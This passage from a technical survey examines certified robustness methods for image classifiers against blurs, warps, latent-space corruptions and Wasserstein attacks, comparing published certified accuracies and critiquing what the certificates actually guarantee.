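Hao and colleagues report the certified accuracies below. CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but a hundred classes. The limits for the blurs and pixelation are on the researchers' own severity scales. For rotation and scaling, the figures in brackets are for *TSS* in the same comparison.

| Transformation and limit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
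|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur, 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Defocus blur, 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur, 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Pixelation, 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Rotation, 50° on MNIST, otherwise 10° | 95.7% (97.4%) | 65.6% (70.6%) | 33.2% (36.7%) |
| Scaling, 30% | 95.9% (97.2%) | 54.3% (58.8%) | 31.2% (37.8%) |

None of the earlier methods in the comparison has a figure for the first four rows. For *TSS*, this is partly because nobody had derived the necessary bounds. Where bounds have been derived by hand, as for rotation and scaling, *TSS* does somewhat better than GSmooth, and Hao and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate Lipschitz bound in *TSS* is the reason. Gaussian blur, shifts, and brightness with contrast need no surrogate. On CIFAR-10, GSmooth is almost four points ahead on Gaussian blur, and the two methods perform about equally on the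 other two.

The researchers also attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers by following the gradient, averaged over the random transformations. Under defocus blur, GSmooth was correct on 25.5% of images, just above its certified 25.0%, and an undefended network was correct on 16.6%. Under pixelation, GSmooth was correct on 49.2%, compared with a certified 45.3%, and the undefended network on 38.2%. No attack pushed accuracy below the certified figure, but this is a weak check because gradient attacks can get stuck, as they did for rotations.

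The choice of certificate matters little for blur that occurs by chance. On a standard set of randomly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, GSmooth correctly classified 77.1% of the images with zoom blur, and a *TSS* classifier 75.2%. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images and offers no guarantee, reached 70.8% on zoom blur but did better than both under brightness changes, with 82.4% against about 72%.

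All these images are at most 32 pixels wide. Larger images would make the surrogate's task harder, because the same average error per pixel value gives a total distance seven times as large on an ImageNet image. In the ImageNet results listed by Korzh and colleagues, a method called GS (probably GSmooth) scores 67% for brightness, 45% for shifts and 0% for Gaussian blur. These transformations all have simple formulas, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a surrogate for defocus blur or pixelation would work at that size.

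### Turning a semantic change into a short vector

A surrogate still needs a program that produces the transformation at any chosen strength. For a change in the weather or the lighting of a room there may be only photographs of the same scene before and after. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use such pairs to train a generator g(z, x), which alters the image x in a way that a vector z describes. The vectors form the generator's latent space. The attacker may choose any picture in the set

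S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

A change to every pixel, such as fog, then corresponds to a vector of moderate length, and the ordinary Gaussian theorem applies to z instead of to the pixels.

Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks trained together. An encoder takes both pictures of a pair and encodes the change between them as a vector. The generator rebuilds the altered picture from the original and this vector. The third network takes only the original as input and predicts which vectors are plausible. Training improves the rebuilt pictures while keeping the encoder's vectors close to the plausible ones. The researchers then rescale the latent space so that plausible vectors follow a standard normal distribution, and set ε to the length of the longest vector the encoder produces on held-out pairs.

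The CIFAR-10 experiment used twelve corruptions at their highest severity, including four blurs, snow, frost, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. This gave 600,000 training pairs and an ε of 28. Half of the corrupted images have vectors no longer than 3.9, and a quarter no longer than 2.7. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out snow, frost, fog and glass blur.

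To certify an image, the program draws 10,000 random vectors, lets the generator produce a corrupted picture from each, and counts the base classifier's answers. Wong and Kolter report these results:

| Noise in latent space | Benign accuracy | Certified at radius 2.7 | Certified at radius 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% |

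In the last row, benign accuracy and the first certified figure are identical. Either every correctly classified image was certified or one of the numbers is an error, and the steep fall to 39.4% makes an error seem likely. For comparison, an ordinary network was 17.8% accurate under attacks of radius 3.9, and a network trained on such attacks was 66.1% accurate.

No image received a certificate at radius 10.2, which would cover three quarters of the corrupted images. At noise 3.19, this radius requires all 10,000 pictures to receive the same label. Wong and Kolter suspect that the random vectors, with a typical length of about 23, come too close to the edge of the learned set. The vectors may be even longer, because noise of 3.19 in a latent space of about 500 dimensions gives a length of about 71, far outside the radius of 28. The generator would then be producing pictures from vectors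 unlike any used in its training.

They also learned lighting changes from a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. At radius 7.35, which covers half of the lighting changes, the smoothed network's label was correct and certified for 12.4% of pixels. Its accuracy without an attacker was 30.7%, compared with 45.2% for a network trained on the differently lit photographs without smoothing. The result is weak, but it applies to changes in lamps and shadows in real rooms, which a brightness certificate does not cover.

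### What the generator has to get right

The certificate covers the pictures that g can produce. It covers real fog only if g can reproduce that fog from some vector within the radius. Wong and Kolter call this the necessary subset property and measure it as the error between a real corrupted picture and the closest generated one. They also prove that a sufficiently low training loss on a pair of pictures guarantees a close match within a certain radius. The theorem does not cover corruptions missing from the data.

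The generator only approximates the corruptions, even those in the data. Its mean squared error on CIFAR-10 test images is 0.005 per pixel value, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 18 of the 255 brightness levels, or a distance of about 3.9 for the whole image. Fischer and colleagues had to cover interpolation errors of only about 0.5 on the same kind of image, and they lost much of their accuracy doing so. Adding pixel noise to cover the generator's error would therefore leave very little to certify.

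Composition is again a problem. The proof fixes the original image x, lets the attacker change z, and compares votes over the images g(z + noise, x) that the generator makes from x. A deployed system receives only the corrupted image x′ = g(z, x). If it runs the same procedure on x′, it corrupts the image a second time, producing g(noise, x′). This would match g(z + noise, x) if corruptions were additive in latent space, but nothing in the training ensures that they are. GSmooth accounts for this mismatch through the term J − A₁. The latent-space certificate has no such term, so it is only distributional.

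In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by testing only generated images. Their generator turns a vector z into an image without an original photograph, so the z behind every test image is known. They compare ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derive the class from them.

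Besides smoothing over z, Zhang and colleagues certify against an attacker who switches attributes on or off inside the generator. The smoothed classifier flips each attribute at random with probability ρ, and the certificate states how many deliberate flips cannot change its answer. If ρ is 0.1, the attribute that an attacker flips keeps its original value in 90% of the random pictures before the attack but in only 10% afterwards. The worst base classifier that fits a vote share p_A above 0.9 answers A on all pictures with the original value, and on a share p_A − 0.9 that has the other value. After the attack, the first group shrinks to 0.1 and the second grows ninefold. The answer survives one flip if

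0.1 + 9(p_A − 0.9) > 0.5,

which requires p_A to be above 0.944.

On generated pictures of birds, the ordinary classifier generally had larger certified radii in latent space than the concept bottleneck model. On an easier task with ten classes, both classified every picture correctly after smoothing and had almost the same radii. With the 1,000 samples per picture used on that task, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius above about 2.5 times the noise level, so the test probably could not reveal a difference between the models. The researchers used only pictures on which both models agreed and treated the shared answer as the correct label, so their accuracy figures measure consistency with that answer. They also warn that real images outside the generator's range may behave differently.

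### Voting over generated views

Other recent work uses generated images for voting without deriving a certificate. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the classification of military vehicles in radar images, where a vehicle's appearance changes strongly with the direction of the radar. A diffusion model uses the received image to generate ten views of the same vehicle from random directions, forming each view by removing noise step by step. The classifier's most frequent answer across these views is the final prediction.

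Under the strongest pixel attack tested, the vote over ten views had a measured accuracy of 94.18%, while the undefended classifier was wrong on every image. The vote also raised accuracy without an attack, from 90.00% to 94.72%. Under an attack that adds three plausible radar reflections to the vehicle, the vote was correct on 85.63% of images, compared with 30.51% for the undefended classifier.

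These figures are empirical robust accuracy, measured under attacks that targeted only the classifier. Brignac and colleagues leave to future work the case of an attacker who knows about the generator and designs the image to mislead it. The comparison with ordinary pixel smoothing, which scored 0% under the same pixel attack at its best setting for clean images, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Noise of only 0.01 reduced that classifier's accuracy on clean images to 28.91%, which suggests that it was not trained on noisy images.

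A certificate would require a bound on how much a change in the received image can shift the distribution of generated views. The generator produces all ten views from the altered image, so a small change could in principle make all of them show a different vehicle.

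## How are free-form warps of an image certified?

A rotation moves every pixel according to a single angle, but creased paper, an unsteady hand or a patient's breathing moves different parts of an image in different directions. A vector field can describe any such warp because it gives the pixel at each position u its own displacement τ(u). The warped image's value at u is the original's value at u + τ(u), computed by bilinear interpolation if that point lies between pixels. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels, so its vector field consists of 2,048 numbers, a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel.

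The familiar geometric transformations are special cases. If positions are measured from the centre of the picture, they have these fields:

- A shift has the same displacement everywhere, τ(u) = t.
- A rotation has τ(u) = Ru − u, where R is a rotation matrix.
- A scaling has τ(u) = (s − 1)u, which shrinks the picture if s is above 1.
- An affine map has τ(u) = Au + t, where A is any 2-by-2 matrix. Its six numbers cover all of the above, as well as shearing and stretching.

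Elastic warps take more parameters to describe. *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (2025) describes them as smooth, non-rigid changes of shape that keep the image continuous. Researchers have added them to training data for handwriting recognition since 2003, and more recently for medical images, where they imitate differences in anatomy between patients.

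The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) searches for a vector field that warps the picture so that the network misclassifies it, with as little local distortion as possible. The attack does not limit how much the pixel values change.

### Noise on the pixel positions

In *DeformRS* (2021), Alfarra and colleagues extend randomized smoothing to vector fields by adding noise to the pixel positions instead of the pixel values. Let p be the list of all pixel positions, and let I(x, q) be the picture obtained by reading the image x at the positions q. For each class c, define

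G_c(x, p) = probability that f(I(x, p + ε)) = c,

where f is the base classifier and ε is a random displacement drawn independently for every pixel. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest G_c.

Their theorem states that the same class still wins at the positions p + ψ if the vector field ψ satisfies

‖ψ‖₂ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, or

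‖ψ‖₁ < λ(p_A − p_B) for noise drawn uniformly between −λ and λ.

Here ‖ψ‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of the displacements, and ‖ψ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The Gaussian formula needs no new proof because the Gaussian theorem holds for any function, and with x fixed, reading the picture and classifying it is a function of the positions.

The formula for uniform noise follows from the overlap between the old and new intervals. If only one number is random, shifting it by ψ replaces a share |ψ|/(2λ) of the draws with new ones from outside the old interval. In the worst case, all the lost draws were classified as A and all the new ones are classified as its closest rival, so A's lead shrinks by |ψ|/λ. With many random numbers, the total share lost is at most the sum of the individual shares, which is why the formula contains a sum of absolute values.

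For a single parameter, the better choice of noise depends on how lopsided the vote is. Uniform noise of up to 10° either way has a standard deviation of 5.8°. With p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, it gives a radius of 6°, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 4.9°. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, uniform noise gives 9.8° and Gaussian noise gives 13.4°.

### Why a radius of two pixels is small

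For full vector fields, Alfarra and colleagues report certified accuracies of 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 pixels. Their detailed results list 69.48% for CIFAR-10 at this radius, with noise of 0.1, so the 60% figure may be a slip or come from another setting. The noise is probably measured in the coordinates common in warping software, which run from −1 to 1 across the image. It would then be about 1.6 pixels, and certifying a radius of 2 pixels would require a p_A of about 0.89. Noise of 0.1 pixels is implausible, because 2 pixels would then be 20 standard deviations, and no feasible number of samples can certify a radius that large.

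A radius of 2 pixels does not cover moving the whole picture by 2 pixels, because the norm combines the displacements of all pixels. Shifting a 32-by-32 picture sideways by 2 pixels gives a field of norm 2√1024 = 64. The paper gives √(2MN) as the norm of a uniform shift on an M-by-N picture, which is about 45 on CIFAR-10. This formula is correct for a shift of one pixel along each axis, which is a diagonal shift of length √2.

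On CIFAR-10, a radius of 2 covers uniform shifts of only a sixteenth of a pixel, rotations of up to about 0.27° and scalings of about half a percent. It also covers larger movements if only a few pixels move, such as one pixel moving by 2 or four pixels moving by 1 each. On an ImageNet picture, the same radius would cover a uniform shift of less than a hundredth of a pixel.

More noise does not solve the problem. To certify the two-pixel shift with p_A = 0.99, σ would have to be 64/2.326, or about 27.5 pixels. Each pixel would then take its value from an independently chosen place almost anywhere in the picture, destroying it. Uniform noise is even less suitable, because the shift has an ℓ1 norm of 2,048. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying the shift would require random displacements of up to 2,048 pixels, 64 times the width of the picture.

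### Describing the warp with fewer numbers

The other version of DeformRS adds noise to a few parameters φ that determine the whole field ν_φ. The base classifier receives I(x, p + ν_{φ+ε}), and the theorem gives a radius for changes to φ. A two-pixel shift now has a norm of 2 for images of any size. All pixels share the same random shift, so the image remains recognisable.

The same construction works with one angle, one scaling factor or the six numbers of an affine map. For smooth warps that are not affine, Alfarra and colleagues use a truncated cosine transform, which builds each component of the field from a few slowly varying waves. If the picture is W pixels wide and H pixels high, the horizontal displacement at column i and row j is a sum of terms

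a_kl · cos(πk(2i + 1)/2W) · cos(πl(2j + 1)/2H),

with columns and rows counted from 0. The researchers use a 2-by-2 block of waves, in which k and l are each 0 or 1. This gives four coefficients for the horizontal displacement and four for the vertical one.

The coefficient with k = l = 0 shifts the whole picture. The wave with k = 1 and l = 0 falls from about 1 at the left edge to about −1 at the right edge. In the horizontal component, it moves the two sides in opposite directions, which stretches or squeezes the picture. In the vertical component, it moves one side up and the other down. Eight numbers can therefore describe gentle bends across the whole picture but not a small bulge on one side.

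Restricting the noise to these waves makes it much less destructive. Suppose the coefficients are scaled so that their norm equals the field's. The two-pixel shift on CIFAR-10 still has norm 64, and certifying it at p_A = 0.99 still requires σ = 27.5. But four random coefficients spread this noise smoothly over 1,024 pixels, so the typical horizontal displacement is 27.5 × √(4/1024), or about 1.7 pixels.

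On ImageNet, the version with few parameters certifies 39% of images for rotations of up to 10°. This figure is hard to compare with Li and colleagues' TSS-DR result for rotations of up to 30°, because the ranges differ and the two certificates guarantee different things about the attacker's image.

### Does the certificate cover a picture that arrives already warped?

The theorem compares I(x, p + ε) with I(x, p + ψ + ε). Both expressions resample the clean image x only once, and the second adds the attacker's displacement ψ to the random displacement ε before resampling. A deployed system doesn't have x. It receives x′ = I(x, p + ψ), which the attacker has already resampled, and resamples it again to compute I(x′, p + ε).

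The difference is easiest to see at a single pixel u. The theorem reads the original at

u + ψ(u) + ε(u).

The deployed system moves from u to u + ε(u) in the received file, whose content there came from a point displaced by ψ at that new position. Ignoring resampling, it therefore reads the original at

u + ε(u) + ψ(u + ε(u)).

The two positions are the same for a uniform shift but usually differ for other warps, even if the pixels are infinitely small. For example, scaling a picture by 1.2 twice gives a factor of 1.44, but adding the affine parameters gives 1.4. The error grows with how much the attacker's displacement changes over the distance that the noise covers.

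Resampling adds a further error, which affects even uniform shifts and can remove the evidence that the classifier relies on. Take a picture of uniform grey, with value 0.5, that contains a small patch of vertical stripes three pixels high and five wide. The columns of the patch have the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The base classifier answers "blank" if the whole picture has one shade and "pattern" otherwise. An attack within the certified radius then works as follows:

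1. Draw Gaussian displacements with a standard deviation of one pixel. Practically every random copy of the clean picture still contains some value other than 0.5, so all 100,000 copies receive the answer "pattern". The certified radius is about 3.8 pixels.
2. The attacker makes each pixel in the first four columns of the patch read the picture half a pixel to its right, and each pixel in the fifth column half a pixel to its left. Every one of these points lies halfway between a black and a white pixel, so every new value is 0.5.
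3. Fifteen pixels have moved by half a pixel, so the field has norm 0.5 × √15, or about 1.94, well within the certified radius.
4. The received file is uniformly grey. Moving its pixels around cannot restore the stripes, so the smoothed classifier answers "blank" every time.

The theorem holds in this example, because reading the clean stripes at the combined positions p + ψ + ε would still show a pattern. But the certificate does not protect a system that receives the attacker's file. The example is extreme, and a real network may rarely fail so completely on a real photograph. For rotation by a single angle, however, the certificate is the same as BaseSPT's, the heuristic whose answer changed within the computed radius on 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images.

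Alfarra and colleagues concede some of this in their discussion of limitations, where they call their guarantee a "more relaxed version of certification". It is valid if the attacker can change only the positions at which a trusted program reads the clean image. A lens-correction step with wrong settings might qualify if the classifier's random displacements enter the same reading step. Most attackers supply finished images, though, and for them the figures of 90%, 60% and 39% are not certified accuracies in the sense used for *TSS*. TSS-DR's guarantee does cover finished images from an attacker, because the method never composes two warps.

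### Limiting the largest displacement

*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020), published a year earlier, gives a deterministic method that avoids both the double resampling and the sum over all pixels. It limits how far any single pixel may move, and in the main experiments that limit is δ along each axis. Setting δ = 0.5 therefore allows a half-pixel shift of the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, the displacement field of that shift has norm 16, eight times the radius that DeformRS certifies there. But δ = 0.5 excludes moving a single pixel by 2, which the DeformRS radius allows.

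The program first computes an interval for each pixel, from the lowest to the highest value it can take. Within one grid square, bilinear interpolation reaches its extremes on the boundary of the area that the pixel can read from. If that area is a rectangle, the program only needs to check its corners. In greyscale images, each pixel can move independently, so some vector field produces any given combination of values within the intervals, and the intervals are exact. For colour images, they are slightly too wide, because one displacement determines all three channels.

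Independent movement produces many pictures that look pixelated and unnatural. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add a smoothness constraint, which says that the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ along each axis:

|τ_x(u) − τ_x(v)| ≤ γ and |τ_y(u) − τ_y(v)| ≤ γ for all neighbours u and v.

A uniform shift satisfies this constraint with γ = 0. The constraint applies to displacements, but a network verifier works with pixel values. The program connects the two with linear bounds, as DeepG does, but expresses them in terms of each pixel's own displacement.

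In one of their examples, a toy network gives the correct answer if pixel b exceeds pixel a by more than 0.125. With δ = 0.5, a can lie between 0 and 0.25 and b between 0.25 and 0.75. Both could be 0.25, so intervals alone prove nothing. The linear bounds are

a ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and b ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w,

where v and w are the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. The bad case needs v = 0.5 and w = −0.5, so the pixels would have to move in opposite directions. If γ = 0.25, v and w can differ by no more than 0.25. The difference b − a is then at least 0.1875, which proves the answer safe.

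Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 images from each dataset. The figures below are for one small network on each dataset and come from their more precise verifier, which solves the network's equations as a mixed-integer linear program.

| Largest displacement δ | MNIST, no smoothness limit | MNIST, γ = 0.1 | MNIST, γ = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, no smoothness limit | CIFAR-10, γ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, γ = 0.001 |
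|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pixels | 97% | 98% | 98% | 47% | 56% | 71% |
| 0.4 pixels | 89% | 91% | 99% | 38% | 46% | 69% |
| 0.5 pixels | 76% | 85% | 89% | 32% | 47% | 53% |

The CIFAR-10 certification rates are probably percentages of the correctly classified images, not of all test images, because the network classifies only 42.6% of test images correctly and yet has a rate of 71%. If so, its certified accuracy at δ = 0.5 is about 14% without a smoothness limit and 23% with the strictest one, and these are the figures to compare with other methods. A larger CIFAR-10 network, with 108,000 neurons, had a certification rate of 89% for δ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, but its benign accuracy was only 27.7%.

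Under the strictest limit, γ = 0.001, the displacement can change by only 0.031 pixels in total along a row of 32 pixels, so the warp is practically a uniform shift. With γ = 0.1, the displacement can change by a full pixel over ten pixels, so the results in these columns are more informative about elastic warps.

The method cannot certify larger movements, including most rotations. A 10° rotation of a CIFAR-10 picture moves the corners by 3.8 pixels, while the tests on that dataset only cover movements of up to half a pixel along each axis. The displacements of neighbouring pixels also differ by up to sin 10°, or 0.17. Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised verifiers for rotation and suggest that a combined method could certify a small free-form warp followed by a rotation.

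For an ImageNet image, computing the pixel intervals takes at most 0.02 seconds and computing the linear bounds takes about four minutes. The researchers ran no certification on ImageNet, however, because ordinary networks of that size are not provably robust and those trained for robustness had very low accuracy. Unlike the DeformRS certificate, the deterministic one covers the image the attacker submits, provided that the attacker uses bilinear interpolation and moves no pixel outside the frame.

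### Elastic and medical warps since then

Most later certificates cover only transformations with few parameters. *3DeformRS* (2022) extends DeformRS to 3D point clouds, including twisting and tapering. Super-DeepG, the 2026 verifier by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, covers affine maps. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* goes beyond affine maps to the perspective changes that a moving camera causes in images of a flat scene.

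Medical imaging would be an obvious use for a free-form certificate, because organs bend and differ between patients, but recent medical certificates address other risks. *CalCErt* (2026) describes one method that combines smoothing with diffusion models to verify segmentation, and another that uses smoothing against noise and changes in the data. Its own certificate is about whether a classifier's stated confidence still matches its accuracy under adversarial perturbations.

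*Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (2026) does certify elastic warps, but for a different property. Registration software computes a warp that aligns one medical scan with another. The warp folds if it reverses the order of neighbouring points, which real tissue cannot do. The certificate proves that no fold occurs anywhere inside a grid cell, including between grid points. On 49 cases, the method produced on average 13 fewer folded cells than ANTs SyN and about 20,460 fewer than NiftyReg, both established registration programs.

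Whether a warp folds the image also matters for classifiers, because it distinguishes plausible elastic warps from scrambled pictures. The smoothness constraint of Ruoss and colleagues prevents folds whenever γ is below 0.5. The full-field version of DeformRS displaces each pixel independently, with no such limit. With noise of 1.6 pixels, neighbouring pixels often swap places, so the base classifier has to learn from pictures that no elastic warp would produce.

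## How can noise on the movement of pixel mass certify against Wasserstein attacks?

A vector field moves the positions at which a program reads an image. An attacker can instead move intensity from one pixel to another. The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, measures the size of such a change. It multiplies each amount of intensity moved by the distance it travels, adds up the results, and takes the smallest total that turns one image into the other.

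Let the pixel values of the images x and x′ be non-negative and sum to 1. Write Π_ij for the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij for the distance between these pixels, known as the ground metric. Then

W(x, x′) = min Σ Π_ij C_ij,

where the minimum runs over all plans Π that take exactly x_i from each pixel i and deliver exactly x′_j to each pixel j.

Take a row of three pixels with values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the second gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the original. Moving 0.1 from the first to the third gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, at a distance of 0.2. The ℓ1 norm of the change is 0.2 both times, because one pixel loses 0.1 and another gains 0.1. Shifting a whole figure by one pixel on a black background gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, however sharp its edges are.

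### The first attack and its successors

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, let the attacker choose any image within a Wasserstein distance ε of the original. A radius of 0.1 allows moving 10% of the intensity by one pixel, or 5% by two. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss.
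2. If the result lies outside the allowed ball, replace it with a nearby image inside.
3. If the network still answers correctly after ten rounds, enlarge the ball a little.

The second step is the hard one because the plan Π for an MNIST digit has 784², or about 615,000, entries, and finding the nearest allowed image exactly in every round would take too long. Wong and colleagues therefore add a term that favours plans which spread intensity over many routes. The modified problem can be solved quickly with the projected Sinkhorn iteration. This method rescales the rows and columns of the plan in turn until they fit the two images, and adjusts one further number to keep the transport cost within ε. To save more time, they let intensity move only within a 5-by-5 block around each pixel.

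At radius 0.1, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. On MNIST, it succeeded on 50% of images at radius 0.5 and on 94% at radius 1. Training on attacked images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius 0.1 to 76%, with 80.7% accuracy on unattacked images.

However, the fast solution left much of the attacker's budget unused. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on random arrays for which the exact answer lies at distance 0.5, and got answers at distances of 0.27 to 0.44. They replaced it with an exact projection and built a faster attack based on the Frank-Wolfe method, which solves a simpler linear problem in each round. With the exact projection, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005. The earlier attack left it at 85.7% with its original settings and at 65.6% with the best settings that ran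 without numerical problems. On 100 ImageNet images at the same radius, accuracy was 7% under the new attack and 38.1% under the old one.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, strengthened the attack differently, by taking larger steps and following the gradient itself instead of only the sign of each component. They tested it on the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their own attack. At a radius of about 0.26, the network kept 91% accuracy under the old attack but only 8% under the new one, so most of its apparent robustness was due to the old attack being weak. Training with stronger attacks produces more robust networks. Wu and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way that reached 59.7% accuracy at radius 0.5 against all three attacks they tried, compared with 0.6% for training with the old attack.

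### Flows between neighbouring pixels

Verifiers that propagate intervals through a network are of little use against Wasserstein attacks. Wong and colleagues point out that even a small budget is enough to empty any single pixel into its neighbours, or to fill it from them. Each pixel's interval must therefore cover its full range of values, and the verifier must allow for all pixels reaching their extremes at once.

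Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, describe a change by its flow instead of by the new pixel values. They use one number for each pair of adjacent pixels, positive if intensity moves right or down and negative if it moves left or up. An MNIST digit has 1,512 such pairs. If v and h are the vertical and horizontal flows, the new value of the pixel in row i and column j is

x′_ij = x_ij + v_(i−1,j) − v_ij + h_(i,j−1) − h_ij,

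with no flow across the edge of the picture.

In the row of three pixels, moving 0.1 by one place gives the flows (0.1, 0). Moving it by two places gives the flows (0.1, 0.1), because the intensity passes through the middle pixel. The absolute flows add up to 0.1 and 0.2, which are the transport costs of the two moves. Levine and Feizi prove that, for whole images, the least total flow that turns one image into another equals their Wasserstein distance, provided the ground metric counts horizontal and vertical steps.

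The word "least" matters in two dimensions because many flows can produce the same change. Sending a mass of 0.1 around a ring of four pixels leaves the image unchanged but has a total flow of 0.4. In a single row of pixels, only one flow produces each change.

The published attacks measure distance in a straight line, while the certificate counts horizontal and vertical steps between pixels. The number of steps is at most √2 times the straight-line distance, a ratio reached by a diagonal neighbour, which is two steps but √2 pixels away. Dividing the certified radius by √2 therefore converts it to the attacks' metric.

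### The theorem and its radius

Flows are exactly additive, because applying them involves no resampling. The smoothed classifier adds independent random flows between all adjacent pixels. Levine and Feizi draw the flows from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ, whose density is proportional to e^(−√2|z|/σ). The certificate follows in four steps:

1. An attack at distance ρ shifts the random flows by amounts whose absolute values sum to ρ.
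2. Shifting one flow by t changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^(√2|t|/σ) at any point. The factors for all flows multiply to at most e^(√2ρ/σ).
3. The probability of the winning class A can therefore fall by at most this factor, and that of any other class can rise by at most this factor.
4. Class A stays ahead as long as p_A e^(−√2ρ/σ) is at least p_B e^(√2ρ/σ).

Solving the last condition for ρ gives the certified radius

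ρ = (σ/(2√2)) ln(p_A/p_B),

or (σ/4) ln(p_A/p_B) for straight-line distance. If σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 in the row of three pixels, the radius is 0.16. The certificate covers moving 0.1 by one place but not by two.

Bounding the share of all the wrong votes together would improve this result. That share starts at 1 − p_A, and the attack can multiply it by at most e^(√2ρ/σ). A keeps its majority as long as the product stays below one half. In the example, this gives a radius of (0.1/√2) ln 50, or 0.28, which covers both moves. The published radii are thus smaller than they need to be, by a factor that approaches two when the vote is nearly unanimous.

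Because flows add exactly, the same calculation also gives an individual certificate for a received image, as it does with pixel noise.

### When flow noise beats pixel noise

An ordinary ℓ1 certificate already provides some protection against Wasserstein attacks. Moving one unit of intensity changes the pixel values by at most two units, one removed and one added, and contributes at least 1 to the Wasserstein distance, because the nearest pixel is one place away. The ℓ1 change is therefore at most twice the Wasserstein distance, so an ℓ1 radius of r guarantees a Wasserstein radius of r/2. This conversion cannot be improved, because moving intensity to an adjacent pixel makes the ℓ1 change exactly twice the Wasserstein distance.

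With Laplace noise on the pixels and the same σ and votes, the ℓ1 radius in the three-pixel example is 0.16. The Wasserstein radius is 0.08, which is too small to cover either move. On real images, where the attacker measures straight-line distance, flow noise's advantage is smaller, a factor of √2 for the same votes.

Flow noise can also improve the classifier's votes. Suppose the classifier relies on the total brightness of a square patch k pixels wide, such as a region that may or may not contain part of a digit. Levine and Feizi compare the variance of this total under pixel noise and flow noise. Pixel noise adds k² independent noise terms to the total, so the variance is k²σ². Flows inside the patch leave the total unchanged, and only the 4k flows across its border change it, so the variance is 4kσ². For a patch ten pixels wide, the standard deviation is 10σ with pixel noise and 6.3σ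 with flow noise.

Flow noise is worse for a single pixel, giving it a standard deviation of 2σ instead of σ. But it can certify the same radius from the same votes with a σ smaller by a factor of √2, and the two methods are then equally noisy on patches two pixels wide. Flow noise should therefore help a classifier that relies on larger regions and hurt one that relies on single-pixel details.

### How far the certificates reach

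Levine and Feizi report the median certified radius, which is the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. They drew 10,000 random copies of each image and allowed a 5% chance of error, which is looser than the 0.1% common elsewhere. The MNIST results below are in straight-line distance.

| Noise σ | Benign accuracy, flow noise | Median radius, flow noise | Benign accuracy, pixel noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
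|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

The best radius with flow noise is about twice the best with pixel noise, more than the factor of √2 alone would give. The base classifiers' accuracy fits the argument about patches. At σ = 0.02, it was 80% with flow noise and 67% with pixel noise.

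On CIFAR-10, where the classifier adds flow noise to each colour channel separately, the best median radius was 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002 and a benign accuracy of 77.6%. At the lowest noise level on each dataset, the number of samples limited the median radius. A unanimous vote of 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 2.03σ, and the median equalled this maximum on both datasets.

The changes these radii allow look tiny to a person. A typical MNIST digit has as much intensity as about 100 white pixels, so a radius of 0.0132 lets an attacker move the intensity of 1.3 white pixels by one pixel. At most, the edge of a stroke would look slightly ragged. On a typical CIFAR-10 picture, the best radius lets an attacker move about 80 of the 255 brightness levels in one colour channel from one pixel to the next.

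Hu and colleagues measured how far common changes move an MNIST image on average. The distance is 0.3 for a light blur, 0.5 for a 5° rotation, and 1.0 for a shift by 5% of the image width. These distances are 23, 38 and 76 times the best median radius. On CIFAR-10, a 5° rotation moves an image more than a thousand times the certified radius. The Wasserstein distance appealed to researchers because it is small for small rotations and shifts, but the certified radii are still far too small to cover them.

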